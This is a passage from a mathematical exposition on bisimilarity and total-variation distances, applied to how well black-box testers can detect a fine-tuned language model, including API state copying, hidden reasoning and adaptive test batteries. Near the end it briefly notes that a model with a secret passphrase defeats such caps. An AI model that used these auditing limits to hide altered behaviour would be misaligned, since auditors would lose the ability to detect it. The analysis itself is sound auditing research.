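This proof depends on how the logic interprets "and". Wild and colleagues point out that the proof would fail with another standard choice, the Łukasiewicz conjunction, which combines the values $r$ and $q$ into $r+q-1$, or 0 if the result is negative. Combining a formula with itself doubles its value's distance from 1, so the values 1 and 0.9 become 1 and 0.8. Three more rounds turn 0.8 into 0.6, 0.2 and finally 0, so the gap grows from 0.1 to 1. Any other gap could grow in the same way, so we could use the logic only to determine whether two states differ,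 not by how much.

### Why the other half needs all the operators

The harder half says that formulas can get as close to the distance as we like. It relies on a second way of calculating the Kantorovich distance, which Turkenburg, Beohar and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Witnesses for Lower Bounds on Behavioural Distances*, use as their definition. Instead of looking for the cheapest transport plan, we look for the function $h$ on states that maximises

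$$\sum_u \bigl(\tau(s)(u)-\tau(t)(u)\bigr)\,h(u),$$

subject to the condition that $h(u)$ and $h(v)$ never differ by more than $\delta(u,v)$. The largest value equals the smallest transport cost. If some formula $\varphi$ had the values of $h$, then "next $\varphi$" would have exactly the gap we want.

To show that the logic can approximate $h$, the proof works up from distances that account for only the first few labels. For any two states, it starts with a formula whose values there differ by nearly as much as the distance allows. It trims this difference to the right size, then shifts the values until they match $h$ in those two states. Subtracting shifts them down, and negating, subtracting and negating again shifts them up. Minimum and maximum then combine the formulas for all the pairs into one that is close to $h$ in every state.

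Komorida, Katsumata and colleagues (2021) compare several proofs of this kind in *Expressivity of Quantitative Modal Logics* and find that all use some form of approximation. They attribute this to a mismatch between behaviour, which can vary continuously, and formulas, which are finite expressions.

The example of the early and late choice shows why minimum matters. Both systems show b or c with probability 0.5 each, but the early system chooses one step sooner, without showing it. A formula built only from labels, constants, negation and "next" has the same value for both systems, because its value depends only on the probabilities of traces. The formula next(min(next b, next c)) distinguishes them by measuring how undecided the system will be after one step. The late system will be in a state where b and c are equally likely, so the value is 0.5. The early system will already have chosen,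 so the value is 0. The difference of 0.5 equals the bisimilarity distance.

The same formula, with "triangle" and "square" in place of b and c, also accounts for van Breugel's two-toss example. Its value is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the fair system and 0.48 × 0.48 = 0.2304 for the biased one. The difference, 0.0196, equals the full distance, although the trace probabilities differ by only 0.0004.

A variation on the early and late choice shows that subtraction is also necessary. Suppose one system always moves to a state that shows b with probability 0.25 and c otherwise. The other moves with equal probability to a state that always shows c or to one that shows b and c equally often. The traces again have the same probabilities, and the distance is 0.25. The formula next(min(next b, next c ⊖ 0.5)) has the value 0.25 for the first system and 0 for the second, so it reaches the full distance. Without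 subtraction, no formula gives a gap larger than 1/6.

The logic is less restrictive than its short list of operators suggests. Van Breugel and Worrell showed that its formulas can approximate every property whose values never differ by more than the distance, so it leaves out only properties that can enlarge a difference. Wild and colleagues add that if a property that never enlarges a difference can be defined in a richer language, first-order logic with probabilities, then formulas that cover only a fixed number of steps are enough to approximate it.

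### Yes-or-no formulas

Formulas with thresholds can greatly enlarge a difference. In Larsen and Skou's original logic, every formula is either true or false, and some are true only when the probability of some next step is above a given number. "The next label is a triangle with probability above 0.49" is true of the fair coin and false of the coin with a probability of 0.48, so a difference of 0.02 between the coins becomes a difference of 1 in truth value.

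A true-or-false logic can still yield the distance. Castiglioni, Gebler and Tini (2016), in *Logical Characterization of Bisimulation Metrics*, write one "mimicking formula" for each process, which records the actions the process can and cannot perform and the probabilities of what follows. They define a distance that compares formulas part by part, and prove that the distance between two processes' mimicking formulas equals the bisimilarity distance between the processes. Their result also covers processes that combine random moves with choices that have no assigned probabilities.

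A distance between mimicking formulas is less useful to an auditor than a gap in the value of a real-valued formula, which is a difference in something measurable, at least in principle. The distance between mimicking formulas compares complete descriptions of the two systems, and anyone who can write those down already knows how the systems work.

### Formulas as evidence

If a formula's values at two states differ by 0.03, the states are at least 0.03 apart, while any choice of step-by-step couplings gives an upper bound on their distance. Someone who claims that two models differ could therefore offer a formula as evidence, and others could check it without repeating the search that found it.

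Turkenburg and colleagues give rules for proving such lower bounds. In one example, one state moves to either of two differently labelled states with probability 0.5 each, while another moves to matching states with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. Giving the first label the value 1 and the second the value 0 proves a distance of at least 0.1. In longer proofs, the values of two later states may differ only by as much as an earlier step has proved. The rules never prove a false bound, and they can prove bounds arbitrarily close to the true distance. Every proof can also be converted into a formula with the same gap.

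A formula shows where to look for a difference between two systems, but a complete explanation of their distance may need an infinite sequence of formulas, as in the example of the system that switches to b. In *Explainability is a Game for Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distances*, Vlasman, Nanah Ji and colleagues (2025) suggest instead explaining the distance with an optimal set of couplings, which is always finite and shows how similar the systems are. Among the optimal sets, they prefer those that delay a visible mismatch for as long as possible.

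The ε-distance, based on the largest mismatch at any single step, has its own logic. *Computing Distinguishing Formulae for Threshold-Based Behavioural Distances* (Forster, Schröder and colleagues, 2026) gives a polynomial-time method for finding a formula in this logic that proves two states of a Markov chain are more than a given ε apart. The logic replaces the expected value with an operator called "generally", whose value is the largest $r$ for which the formula inside it has a value of at least $r$ with probability at least $r$. The paper's general framework explicitly excludes Kantorovich-type distances, so the result does not carry over to the bisimilarity distance.

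König and Mika-Michalski (2017), in *(Metric) Bisimulation Games and Real-Valued Modal Logics for Coalgebras*, turn a distinguishing formula into a strategy for a game. One player tries to show that two states are more than ε apart, and the other tries to prevent this. The first player uses the formula to choose what to do in each round. A black-box tester may not be able to follow the same strategy because, unlike the player, it doesn't know the transition probabilities.

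### Tests that copy a state

To evaluate the formula next(min(next b, next c)), for example, a tester has to let the system take one step and then find the probabilities of b and c from the state it reaches. A single run shows only one label from that state, so the tester would have to return to it and try again, without knowing which state it is.

Larsen and Skou's theory of testing lets the tester copy the system and experiment on each copy separately. *Domain Theory, Testing and Simulation for Labelled Markov Processes* (van Breugel, Mislove and colleagues, 2005) describes the system as a black box with one button for each action. When the tester presses a button, either it goes down and the system moves to a new hidden state, or it doesn't and the system has refused the action. The tester can also save the state at any time and restore it later, which amounts to copying the system.

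A test in this theory is a finite tree. The simplest test does nothing and always succeeds. The test $at$ presses button $a$ and, if the button goes down, continues with test $t$. The test $t_1\cdot t_2$ makes two copies of the current state, runs $t_1$ on one and $t_2$ on the other, and succeeds if both do. If $P(s,t)$ is the probability that state $s$ passes test $t$, and $\tau_a(s)(u)$ is the probability of moving to $u$ when the tester presses $a$, then

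$$P(s,at)=\sum_u\tau_a(s)(u)\,P(u,t),\qquad P(s,t_1\cdot t_2)=P(s,t_1)\,P(s,t_2).$$

Larsen and Skou showed in the 1991 version of their paper that such tests can distinguish any two non-bisimilar processes with probability as close to 1 as the tester likes. Their proof required all transition probabilities to be whole-number multiples of some fixed amount, and it required the tester to record which parts of a test failed as well as which succeeded. Van Breugel and colleagues removed both requirements. They proved that two states are bisimilar exactly when they pass every tree-shaped test with the same probability, even if the system has a continuum of states.

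Their example is a version of the early and late choice. After button $a$, one process always reaches a state that accepts button $b$ with probability ½. The other reaches either a state that always accepts $b$ or one that never does, with probability ½ each. Any test without copying gives the same result for both, since pressing $a$ and then $b$ succeeds half the time either way. The test $a(b\cdot b)$ presses $a$, copies the state and presses $b$ on both copies. The first process passes with probability ½ × ½ = ¼. The second passes with probability ½, because its two copies either both accept $b$ or both refuse it.

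In the proof, copying makes up for the missing minimum. With copies, a tester can measure products of pass probabilities, and weighted sums of these products give polynomials in those probabilities. The minimum of $x$ and $y$ is $\tfrac12(x+y)-\tfrac12|x-y|$, and polynomials can approximate the absolute value as closely as we like. The tester can therefore approximate the minimum by combining the results of enough copying tests, even though no single run reveals it.

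Van Breugel and colleagues also consider tests that combine the results of copies with "and" and "or". These tests can count how many copies succeed. For any formula and any two numbers α < β, they construct a single test that almost always succeeds in states where the formula's value is at least β and almost always fails in states where it is at most α. When the formula begins with "next", the test makes many copies, runs a smaller test on each, and succeeds if the fraction of successes exceeds the midpoint of α and β.

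One coin shows a triangle with probability 0.50 and another with probability 0.48, so the distance between them is 0.02. A tester can make 50,000 copies of the state before the toss, run each copy, and pass the coin if the fraction of triangles is above 0.49. By Chebyshev's inequality, this test gives the wrong result at most 5% of the time for either coin, so its pass probabilities for the two coins differ by at least 0.90.

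### How copying enlarges a gap

The bisimilarity distance bounds the gap of every formula, but some copying tests have a larger gap. Suppose two states are 0.1 apart and pass a simple test with probabilities 1 and 0.9. With two copies, the probabilities of passing both times are 1 and 0.81, so the gap is 0.19, almost twice the distance. With ten copies, the second probability falls to about 0.35 and the gap grows to about 0.65.

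The growth does have a limit, which follows from the definitions. Suppose two states $s$ and $t$ pass $n$ simple tests with probabilities $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and $y_1,\dots,y_n$. We can turn the product of the $x$'s into the product of the $y$'s by replacing one factor at a time. All the other factors are at most 1, so replacing $x_i$ with $y_i$ changes the product by at most $|x_i-y_i|$. None of these differences is larger than the distance, so

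$$\Bigl|\prod_{i=1}^n x_i-\prod_{i=1}^n y_i\Bigr|\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^n|x_i-y_i|\;\le\;n\,\delta(s,t).$$

The same cap holds if the tester makes the copies partway through, where $n$ is the number of branches the tree ends in. If the two systems are in states $u$ and $v$ when the copying starts, the gap from there is at most $n\,\delta(u,v)$. Under the best couplings, the average of $\delta(u,v)$ over the pairs they might have reached is at most $\delta(s,t)$, so the gap for the whole test is at most $n\,\delta(s,t)$.

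In the toy example, a tester could let the model write its first token, copy the state, and pass the model if the first token and both continuations are "yes". The reference model passes with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 and the fine-tuned model with probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405. The gap of 0.28 is larger than the distance of 0.20 but below the two-copy cap of 0.40.

The cap still holds if the test returns a complete record of every branch instead of "pass or fail". If we run the two systems together under the best couplings, each branch has some chance of a mismatch, and the chance of a mismatch in at least one branch is at most the sum of these chances. Drawing repeated independent samples from the same prompt is the special case in which the tester makes all the copies at the start.

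A small distance alone therefore does little to limit a tester who can make unlimited copies. If the distance is 0.001, no single output can distinguish the fine-tuned model by a gap of more than 0.001, but with 1,000 copies the bound rises to 1, which allows any gap.

### Does a language-model API allow copying?

Language models are unusual because a tester can often restart them from the same visible state. Most physical systems don't allow this. For example, a tester can't rerun a worn machine's morning to see what else it would have done afterward. With many chat APIs, the user's software sends the entire conversation with each new message, and the model computes its reply from that text alone. Resending the conversation therefore restores the visible state, and if the model's state is simply the text in its context window, the copy is exact.

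The interface determines when a tester can copy a model's state. If an API accepts the beginning of a response and lets the model continue it, the tester can copy the state after any token. If the API accepts only complete messages, the tester can copy the state only between turns.

In Larsen and Skou's theory of testing, the tester can copy only states that the system has reached, but a tester with an API can often write any conversation, including replies that the model never gave. In the toy example, a tester can send a response that already begins with "yes" and ask the model to continue. A single continuation then has a gap of 0.4, twice the distance at the original prompt. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since the distance between the models after a first "yes" is also 0.4. The relevant distance for any test is therefore the one at the text where the test starts.

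In the example of van Breugel and colleagues, copying revealed a difference that no number of ordinary runs could. In a language model with no hidden tokens, however, an early choice is a visible token, so two models with the same trace probabilities from a prompt behave identically at every later point they can reach from it. Copying can then only make it easier to detect differences that ordinary runs could also reveal.

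Hidden reasoning changes this. In the earlier pair, both models write the same stock opening sentence, but only one has already chosen "yes" or "no" in its hidden reasoning. If both answers are equally likely, the bisimilarity distance is 0.5. If a tester could copy the full state after the opening sentence, the copies of the model that chose early would always agree. But if the tester resends only the visible text and that model reasons afresh, it makes a new choice each time. Both models then give two "yes" answers with probability ¼, and the tester can't tell them apart this way.

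Copying between turns still works if the provider discards the hidden reasoning after each reply, since the next reply then depends only on the visible conversation. It also works if the API returns the reasoning in encrypted form and accepts it back with the next message, because the tester only has to resend the encrypted text and doesn't need to read it.

If the provider stores notes about a user and adds them to later conversations, the first copy can affect the second. The results are then no longer independent, so we can't just multiply their probabilities. The cap of $n$ times the distance can also fail, because two models might behave identically in a fresh conversation but differently once their notes mention an earlier one. To get a valid cap, we would have to include the notes in the state and treat the whole battery as one long run.

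Tools raise similar difficulties. A model that searches the web may get different results an hour later, and one that edits files or sends emails changes the world that the next copy starts from. Resending the conversation doesn't undo these changes. If the tools run on the tester's own computer, the tester can make the copies comparable again by recording each tool's result and returning the same one every time. If they run on the provider's servers, two copies may behave differently because a search result changed, and a careless auditor could mistake this for evidence of fine-tuning.

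## Does the distance bound what one output can reveal?

Yes. Suppose a tester sends a prompt and reads one response. Whatever rule the tester uses to score it, the true-positive rate exceeds the false-positive rate by at most the bisimilarity distance between the two models at that prompt. For any two states $s$ and $t$ of a labelled Markov chain,

$$\mathrm{TV}(s,t)\;\le\;\delta(s,t),$$

where $\mathrm{TV}(s,t)$ is the total variation distance between the traces that start from $s$ and those that start from $t$.

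To prove this, we run one copy of the chain from $s$ and another from $t$, choosing the coupling at each step to minimize the probability that their labels ever differ. This minimum is $\delta(s,t)$. When the copies are in states $u$ and $v$, any coupling of $\tau(u)$ and $\tau(v)$ preserves both distributions, so the first copy moves according to $\tau(u)$, whatever $v$ is. The first copy therefore produces each trace with the same probability as the chain started in $s$, and the second does the same for $t$. So the joint run is a coupling of the two trace distributions, and under any such coupling, the probability that the traces differ is an upper bound on the total variation distance.

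Because the couplings behind $\delta$ can't look ahead, the bound is loose exactly when looking ahead would help the two runs agree.

The inequality seems to date from 2012, when Chen and colleagues stated it as their "Coupling Lemma" and a corollary, without writing out the proof. They describe it as a quantitative version of the folklore fact that bisimilar states give every property of a trace the same probability. Bian and Abate credit them with it, as do Bacci, Bacci and colleagues (2018) in *On the Metric-based Approximate Minimization of Markov Chains*. Kiefer (2018), in *On Computing the Total Variation Distance of Hidden Markov Models*, also cites the bound, and proves that no algorithm can always decide whether the total variation distance exceeds a given number.

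Chen and colleagues recount that Chatterjee and co-authors had already extended the bound on formulas to the quantitative mu-calculus, which covers the properties of traces that a finite automaton can check. But the best event for distinguishing two chains may be outside that class. In an example from Chen and Kiefer, the best event is that a trace contains at least as many a's as b's before an endless run of c's. No finite automaton can recognise this event, because it would have to keep an unlimited count.

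Similar inequalities hold for other kinds of system. *Metric Reasoning About λ-Terms* (Crubillé and Dal Lago, 2018) proves one for a small probabilistic programming language in which a function can use its argument at most once, and shows that the two distances don't always coincide. *Distances for Weighted Transition Systems* (2011) proves one for systems whose transitions have weights instead of probabilities. It also shows that, apart from trivial cases, closeness in traces doesn't guarantee closeness step by step.

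### A small mismatch at every step

Sometimes all we know is that the two systems never differ by much at any single step, which is what an ε-bisimulation expresses. Bian and Abate prove that if two states are ε-bisimilar, then the total variation distance between their traces after $k$ steps satisfies

$$\mathrm{TV}_k(s,t)\;\le\;1-(1-\varepsilon)^k\;\le\;k\varepsilon.$$

The proof pairs up the next moves of two related states so that, except for a probability of at most ε, they lead to related states again. This can require splitting a move's probability between partners, because a state may be related to several others that aren't related to each other. In the proof's example, one system moves to a particular state with probability 1/3, which has to be split into two parts of 1/6 with different partners. An extension of Hall's matching theorem, a classical result about when everyone on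 a list can get an acceptable partner, guarantees that a suitable split always exists.

The rest of the proof is by induction on $k$. Suppose the traces from any related pair differ by at most $b$ over the remaining $k-1$ steps. Then over $k$ steps they differ by at most $\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)b$, because either the pairing fails at the first step or it succeeds and the later steps contribute at most $b$. Starting from $b=0$, this gives $1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$.

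No bound in ε and $k$ smaller than $1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$ holds for every chain. A system that switches permanently from a to b with probability ε per step has shown a b within $k$ steps with exactly this probability, while a system that always shows a never shows b.

For a particular pair of systems, though, the bound can be much larger than the actual difference. Bian and Abate test it on an invented weather model in which rain depends on humidity and on the previous day's rain. They make the model finite by dividing the humidity scale into 1,000 bands, and the result is 0.001-bisimilar to the original. The finite model gives a probability of 0.365437 for two consecutive rainy days among the next three, and the theorem guarantees that this is within 0.003 of the exact value. The exact value is 0.365845, so the error is about 0.0004, roughly a seventh of the bound.

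The bound $1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$ approaches 1 as $k$ grows, so it is weak for very long traces. But language models usually stop, which allows a better bound. Two responses can first disagree at token $i$ only if neither has ended before then, so the probability of a first disagreement there is at most ε times the probability that the reference model's response has at least $i$ tokens. Summing over all $i$ shows that the total variation distance is at most ε times the reference model's average response length. If ε is 0.001 and the average response has 300 tokens, the distance is at most 0.3, even if some responses run much longer. For general chains, there is a known bound on how much ε-bisimilar states can differ in their probability of ever reaching a given set of states. Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024) show in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* that this bound is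 tight.

### Two sums over token sequences

For a language model whose tokens are all visible, both distances have explicit formulas, which makes it easy to see how they differ. The derivation below uses only the definitions. Let $\delta_n$ and $\mathrm{TV}_n$ be the two distances when the tester reads the first $n$ tokens. If a response ends early, we treat it as repeating the end token. Repeatedly substituting the earlier formula for $D(h)$, the distance after text $h$, into itself gives

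$$1-\delta_n=\sum_{x_1\dots x_n}\ \prod_{i=1}^{n}\min\{p(x_i\mid x_{<i}),\,q(x_i\mid x_{<i})\},$$

where $x_{<i}$ is the text before token $i$. Applying the definition of total variation distance to whole sequences gives

$$1-\mathrm{TV}_n=\sum_{x_1\dots x_n}\min\Bigl\{\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid x_{<i}),\ \prod_{i=1}^{n}q(x_i\mid x_{<i})\Bigr\}.$$

The first sum takes the smaller probability at each token and multiplies the results, while the second multiplies each model's token probabilities and takes the smaller product. A product of minimums can't be larger than either model's product, so the first sum is never larger than the second. This proves the central inequality again for language models.

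Suppose the reference model writes "yes" or "no" with probability 0.5 each at every step, and the fine-tuned model writes "yes" with probability 0.6 and "no" with probability 0.4, whatever came before. At each step, the smaller of the two models' probabilities is 0.5 for "yes" and 0.4 for "no". These add up to 0.9, so $\delta_n=1-0.9^n$. The total variation distance can be computed from the distribution of the number of "yes" tokens under each model.

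| Tokens read | Bisimilarity distance | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.69 |

The bound is exact for one token but too high for two. For example, the sequence "yes no" has probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 under the reference model and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 under the fine-tuned model, so the two models overlap by 0.24 on the whole sequence. The step-by-step coupling multiplies the smaller probability at each token, which gives an overlap of only 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. The first token is more likely under the fine-tuned model and the second under the reference model, so the differences almost cancel in the full products, but the coupling loses some agreement at both tokens. The sequence "no yes" also loses 0.04, and the two losses account for the whole gap between the bound of 0.19 and the total variation distance of 0.11.

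There is no such loss on a sequence if one model gives every token in it at least as high a probability as the other does. If this is true of all sequences, the bound is exact. The bound is loose when a typical response contains some tokens that favour the reference model and others that favour the fine-tuned one.

Two very different kinds of fine-tuning can therefore have the same bound. Suppose the models' next-token distributions are 0.001 apart at every step, and a tester reads 500 tokens. The bound is $1-0.999^{500}$, or about 0.39. If the reference model never writes a certain token, and the fine-tuned model writes it with probability 0.001 at each step but otherwise behaves identically, the total variation distance is also 0.39, because a single appearance of that token identifies the fine-tuned model. But if the fine-tuned model only raises the probability of "yes" from 0.5 to 0.501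 at each step, the total variation distance is about 0.018. The best guesser would then be right about 51% of the time, while the bound allows up to 70%.

In the second case, the bound grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens while it is well below 1. The total variation distance grows only with the square root of that number, because the tester has to distinguish a small drift from random variation in the count of "yes" tokens. With four times as many tokens, the bound is almost four times as large, but the tester can learn only twice as much. Real fine-tuning probably combines the two cases, with many slight shifts in ordinary wording and a few responses that the reference model would hardly ever give.

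### The same coupling in speculative decoding

Engineers already use the step-by-step coupling to speed up language models. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes a block of tokens, and a large target model checks the whole block in parallel. The algorithm accepts some of the tokens and corrects the first one it rejects, so that the final text has exactly the target model's distribution. The standard rule, described in *Block Verification Accelerates Speculative Decoding* (Sun, Mendlovic and colleagues, 2024), always accepts a token if the target model gives it at least as high a probability as the draft model does. Otherwise, the rule accepts the token with probability equal to the target's probability divided by the draft's.

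Averaged over the tokens that the draft model might propose, the chance of acceptance is the sum of the smaller probabilities, or 1 minus the total variation distance for that token. *Trees from Marginals* (2026) points out that no other rule can do better for a single token. It follows that the standard rule accepts an entire block of $n$ tokens with probability $1-\delta_n$, where $\delta_n$ is the distance between the draft and target models. (Sun and colleagues don't mention bisimilarity, but their acceptance rule multiplied over the block gives the product-of-minimums formula.)

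Sun and colleagues noticed that the standard rule isn't the best one for a whole block. In their example, the target model writes A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3, and the draft model does the reverse. The standard rule accepts both tokens of a two-token block with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, so the bisimilarity distance is 5/9. A rule that used the probabilities of all four possible pairs could accept both tokens with probability 6/9, so the total variation distance is 3/9, the same as for a single token. Reading a second token therefore doesn't make the models easier to tell apart, although the bound given by the bisimilarity distance rises from 3/9 to 5/9.

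Their improved method, block verification, uses the probabilities along the whole drafted block to determine how much of it to keep. In the example, it accepts 11/9 tokens on average, compared with 10/9 for the standard rule and 12/9 for the rule with full information. With two of Google's PaLM 2 models and blocks of eight tokens, it produced an average of 8.3% more tokens per call to the target model, with gains ranging from 7.0% to 10.1% across datasets.

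This is evidence that the bound is loose for real language models as well as invented ones. Block verification is a way of coupling the drafted text and the final text, and it keeps them in agreement for longer than the step-by-step coupling does. But the gain is only a minimum estimate of the looseness. As *Greedy Multi-Path Block Verification for Faster Decoding in Speculative Sampling* (2026) explains, block verification is the best possible method among those that use only the probabilities along the drafted text, and a coupling that used the probabilities of every possible text might do better. The figure also doesn't transfer directly to an audit, because a fine-tuned model is usually much closer to its reference than a small draft model is to a large target, and a tester can read far more than eight tokens.

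### Discounted distances and fixed horizons

Discounted distances are often easier to calculate, but they give a much weaker bound on what a tester can learn from a long response. Let $d$ be the discounted distance with factor $c$, and let $T$ be the step at which the joint run first shows different labels. Under the best couplings, $d$ is the average of $c^T$, counting runs that never mismatch as 0. Every run with a mismatch in the first $n$ steps contributes at least $c^n$ to this average, so such runs have a total probability of at most $d/c^n$. Therefore

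$$\mathrm{TV}_n\;\le\;\frac{d}{c^n}.$$

With $c=0.99$ and $n=500$, the denominator is about 0.0066, so the bound is below 1, and therefore informative, only when the discounted distance is below 0.0066. For the models with an odd token that appears with probability 0.001 at each step, the discounted distance is about 0.09. This gives a bound of almost 14, while the true value is 0.39.

A discount factor closer to 1 tightens the bound. If $c=1-1/n$ and $n$ is large, then $c^n$ is about 0.37, and dividing by it multiplies the distance by only about 2.7. For 500 tokens, $c$ is 0.998, the discounted distance between the same two models is about 0.33, and the bound is about 0.91, which is valid but more than twice the true value. Someone who knows the horizon in advance can do better by running the iteration for exactly $n$ rounds without discounting, which gives $\delta_n$.

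Bacci and colleagues prove that if a tester stops at random, continuing with probability $c$ at each step, the total variation distance between the outputs it sees from the two models is at most the discounted distance itself, with no division. With $c=0.99$, the tester reads about 100 tokens on average, and the bound for the models with the odd token is 0.09.

### When the text does not show the state

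If the tester sees the whole prompt and every token, the text determines the model's state. Models with the same trace probabilities then behave identically at every later point, so one distance is 0 exactly when the other is.

We can go further and limit how loose the bound is. Imagine a hybrid that writes the first $i-1$ tokens with the reference model and token $i$ with the fine-tuned model. It differs from the reference model only in its last token. The total variation distance between them is therefore the average mismatch at token $i$ over texts that the reference model writes, and the probability that the joint run first disagrees at token $i$ is no greater than that. The hybrid's distance from the fine-tuned model is $\mathrm{TV}_{i-1}$, since those two differ only in how they write the earlier tokens. By the triangle inequality, the average mismatch at token $i$ is then at most $\mathrm{TV}_i+\mathrm{TV}_{i-1}$.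 Adding this up over all the tokens gives

$$\mathrm{TV}_n\;\le\;\delta_n\;\le\;(2n-1)\,\mathrm{TV}_n.$$

For the two-token example, this puts the bisimilarity distance between 0.11 and 0.33, and the actual value is 0.19.

With hidden reasoning or stored memory, the text no longer determines the state, and no upper limit of this kind holds. In the example of early and late choice, the systems had identical traces but were 0.5 apart. This extra distance depends on how uncertain the hidden choice is. If the answer is "yes" with probability $a$, the same calculation gives a distance of $2a(1-a)$, so a model that answers "yes" 99% of the time would be about 0.02 from its counterpart.

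One remedy is to leave the hidden state out of the description. For each visible text, we average the next-token probabilities over all the hidden reasoning that could have produced it. This gives a new chain whose only states are visible texts. Its traces have the same probabilities as before, so the product-of-minimums formula for the new chain is also a valid bound on the total variation distance. For the early and late choice, this bound is 0, which matches the true distance.

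But averaging can also make the bound worse. Suppose a model picks one of two hidden personas at the start of each response. One writes "yes" with probability 0.55 at every token and the other with probability 0.45. The reference model picks each persona half the time, while the fine-tuned model picks the first 60% of the time. If the coupling can use the hidden state, the models pick the same persona with probability 0.9 and then write the same tokens, so the distance is at most 0.1. If we average over the personas instead, the next-token probabilities differ slightly at almost every step, and the resulting bound rises to roughly 0.17 after 20 tokens and keeps growing. Both bounds are valid, so anyone who can calculate both should use the smaller one.

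Researchers have also defined versions of bisimulation that are closer to trace equivalence. Distribution-based bisimulation compares probability distributions over hidden states instead of individual states. *Distribution-based Bisimulation for Labelled Markov Processes* (Yang, Jansen and Zhang, 2017) defines it for processes that respond to actions. In the corresponding definition for a labelled Markov chain, two related distributions must give each label the same total probability, and the parts of the distributions with that label must be related again after the next step. In the example of early and late choice, an equal mixture of the middle states B and C is compared with the middle state M. Both lead to b and c with probability 0.5 each, so the two systems count as equivalent.

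Yang and colleagues prove that ordinary bisimilarity implies their version, but not the reverse. Their version coincides with trace equivalence. They also define a distance between states, which is the largest difference in the probability of any single sequence. It is 0 exactly when the traces have the same probabilities, but it isn't an upper bound on total variation distance, because a tester can combine many sequences into one event. For the models that write "yes" with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the largest difference is 0.11, for the sequence "yes yes". It stays at 0.11 for longer responses, while the total variation distance reaches 0.69 after 100 tokens.

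Chen and Kiefer obtain a valid bound from distributions over hidden states. For every visible text of length $k$, they take the probability that each system produces the text and ends up in each hidden state. They then find the largest part of one system's probability that is trace-equivalent to a part of the other's. No observer can tell those parts apart from then on, so they count as agreement. One minus the total agreement across all texts of length $k$ is an upper bound on the total variation distance over unlimited traces, and it converges to the exact value as $k$ increases. The early and late systems are trace-equivalent from the start, so their bound is 0 at $k = 0$. In the persona example, the two models share a probability of 0.5 on the first persona and 0.4 on the second, so the bound is 0.1 before the first token.

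This method is less useful for two ordinary language models without hidden tokens. After fine-tuning, hardly any text has exactly the same continuation probabilities under both models, so there is almost nothing to match until the responses have ended. The method then gives the exact total variation distance, but only by comparing the two models' probabilities for every possible response.

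## How does the bound grow with the number of tests?

The bound grows at most in proportion to the number of runs, and often much more slowly. The earlier argument about copying gave a cap of $m$ times the distance for $m$ copies by adding up the chances of a mismatch. Multiplying the chances of agreement instead gives a slightly smaller cap.

Suppose a tester sends the same prompt $m$ times, each time in a fresh conversation, and the two models' responses to it have a total variation distance of at most $d$. The bisimilarity distance at the prompt is one valid choice of $d$. For each run, we couple the two responses so that they differ with probability at most $d$, using new randomness each time. All $m$ pairs of responses then agree with probability at least $(1-d)^m$. Each model, seen alone, still produces $m$ independent responses with the right probabilities, so this is a coupling of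 the two complete records, and therefore

$$\text{separation}\;\le\;1-(1-d)^m\;\le\;md.$$

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, uses the same proof as a step towards limits on safety testing.

If the prompts differ, each run $i$ has its own distance $d_i$, and the cap becomes $1-\prod_i(1-d_i)$. For two runs this is $d_1+d_2-d_1d_2$, a coupling estimate that also appears in Kontorovich (2024), *On the tensorization of the variational distance*.

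A battery of 25 prompts with 10 samples each takes 250 runs. If the distance is 0.01 on every prompt, the cap is $1-0.99^{250}$, or about 0.92, which hardly restricts the tester. If the distance is 0.001, the cap is about 0.22. The best guesser would then be right at most 61% of the time, and an auditor who tolerates false alarms 5% of the time could catch the fine-tuned model at most 27% of the time.

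A single prompt with an unusually large distance can account for most of the cap. If all 25 prompts have a distance of 0.001, the cap is 0.22. If one of them has a distance of 0.05 instead, the cap rises to 0.53, although only 10 of the 250 runs use that prompt.

### Testers who choose prompts as they go

Testers usually follow up strange answers, so each prompt may depend on all the earlier answers. The formula still holds for such adaptive testers if $d$ is the largest distance over all the prompts they may send.

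To see why, let $p_x$ and $q_x$ be the two models' distributions over responses to prompt $x$. They overlap by at least $1-d$, so we can split both into a shared part and a remainder:

$$p_x=(1-d)\,r_x+d\,p'_x,\qquad q_x=(1-d)\,r_x+d\,q'_x.$$

Before the tester types anything, we toss $m$ biased coins, one per run, each landing on "shared" with probability $1-d$. On a run whose coin landed on "shared", both models give the same response, drawn from $r_x$. Otherwise each draws from its own remainder. If all the coins land on "shared", the models give the same first answer, so the tester sends both the same second prompt, and so on to the end. This happens with probability $(1-d)^m$ whatever the tester's strategy. (If the strategy is itself random, we use the same random choices with both models.)

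Cryptographers have a more general version of this argument, because their attackers also choose queries adaptively. In *Coupling of Random Systems*, Lanzenberger and Maurer prove a result for any two systems that answer queries at random, even if the answers depend on earlier rounds. The best adaptive tester's advantage equals the probability that the two systems differ when we fix all their randomness in advance and couple it to make that probability as small as possible. So a coupling can give the best tester's exact advantage even for a model that stores notes between conversations, although finding that coupling may be very hard.

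The formula also appears in differential privacy, which limits how much the answer to a database query can depend on one person's data. *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026) points out that a limit of $d$ on total variation distance is a special case of the standard differential privacy condition. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) covers adaptive queries with a different limit for each query, and its result reduces to $1-\prod_i(1-d_i)$ in this special case.

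Using the largest distance can make the cap much weaker. In the battery with one unusual prompt, an adaptive tester might send that prompt all 250 times, which would raise the cap above 0.99999. The cap is even weaker for a model with a secret passphrase, because the largest distance may be 1.

There is a less pessimistic cap for a tester whose strategy is known. The two transcripts are identical until the models first disagree. The probability that this happens at run $i$ is therefore at most the average distance of the $i$-th prompt, taken over conversations with the reference model. Adding up the runs gives

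$$\text{separation}\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^m \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\bigl[d(x_i)\bigr],$$

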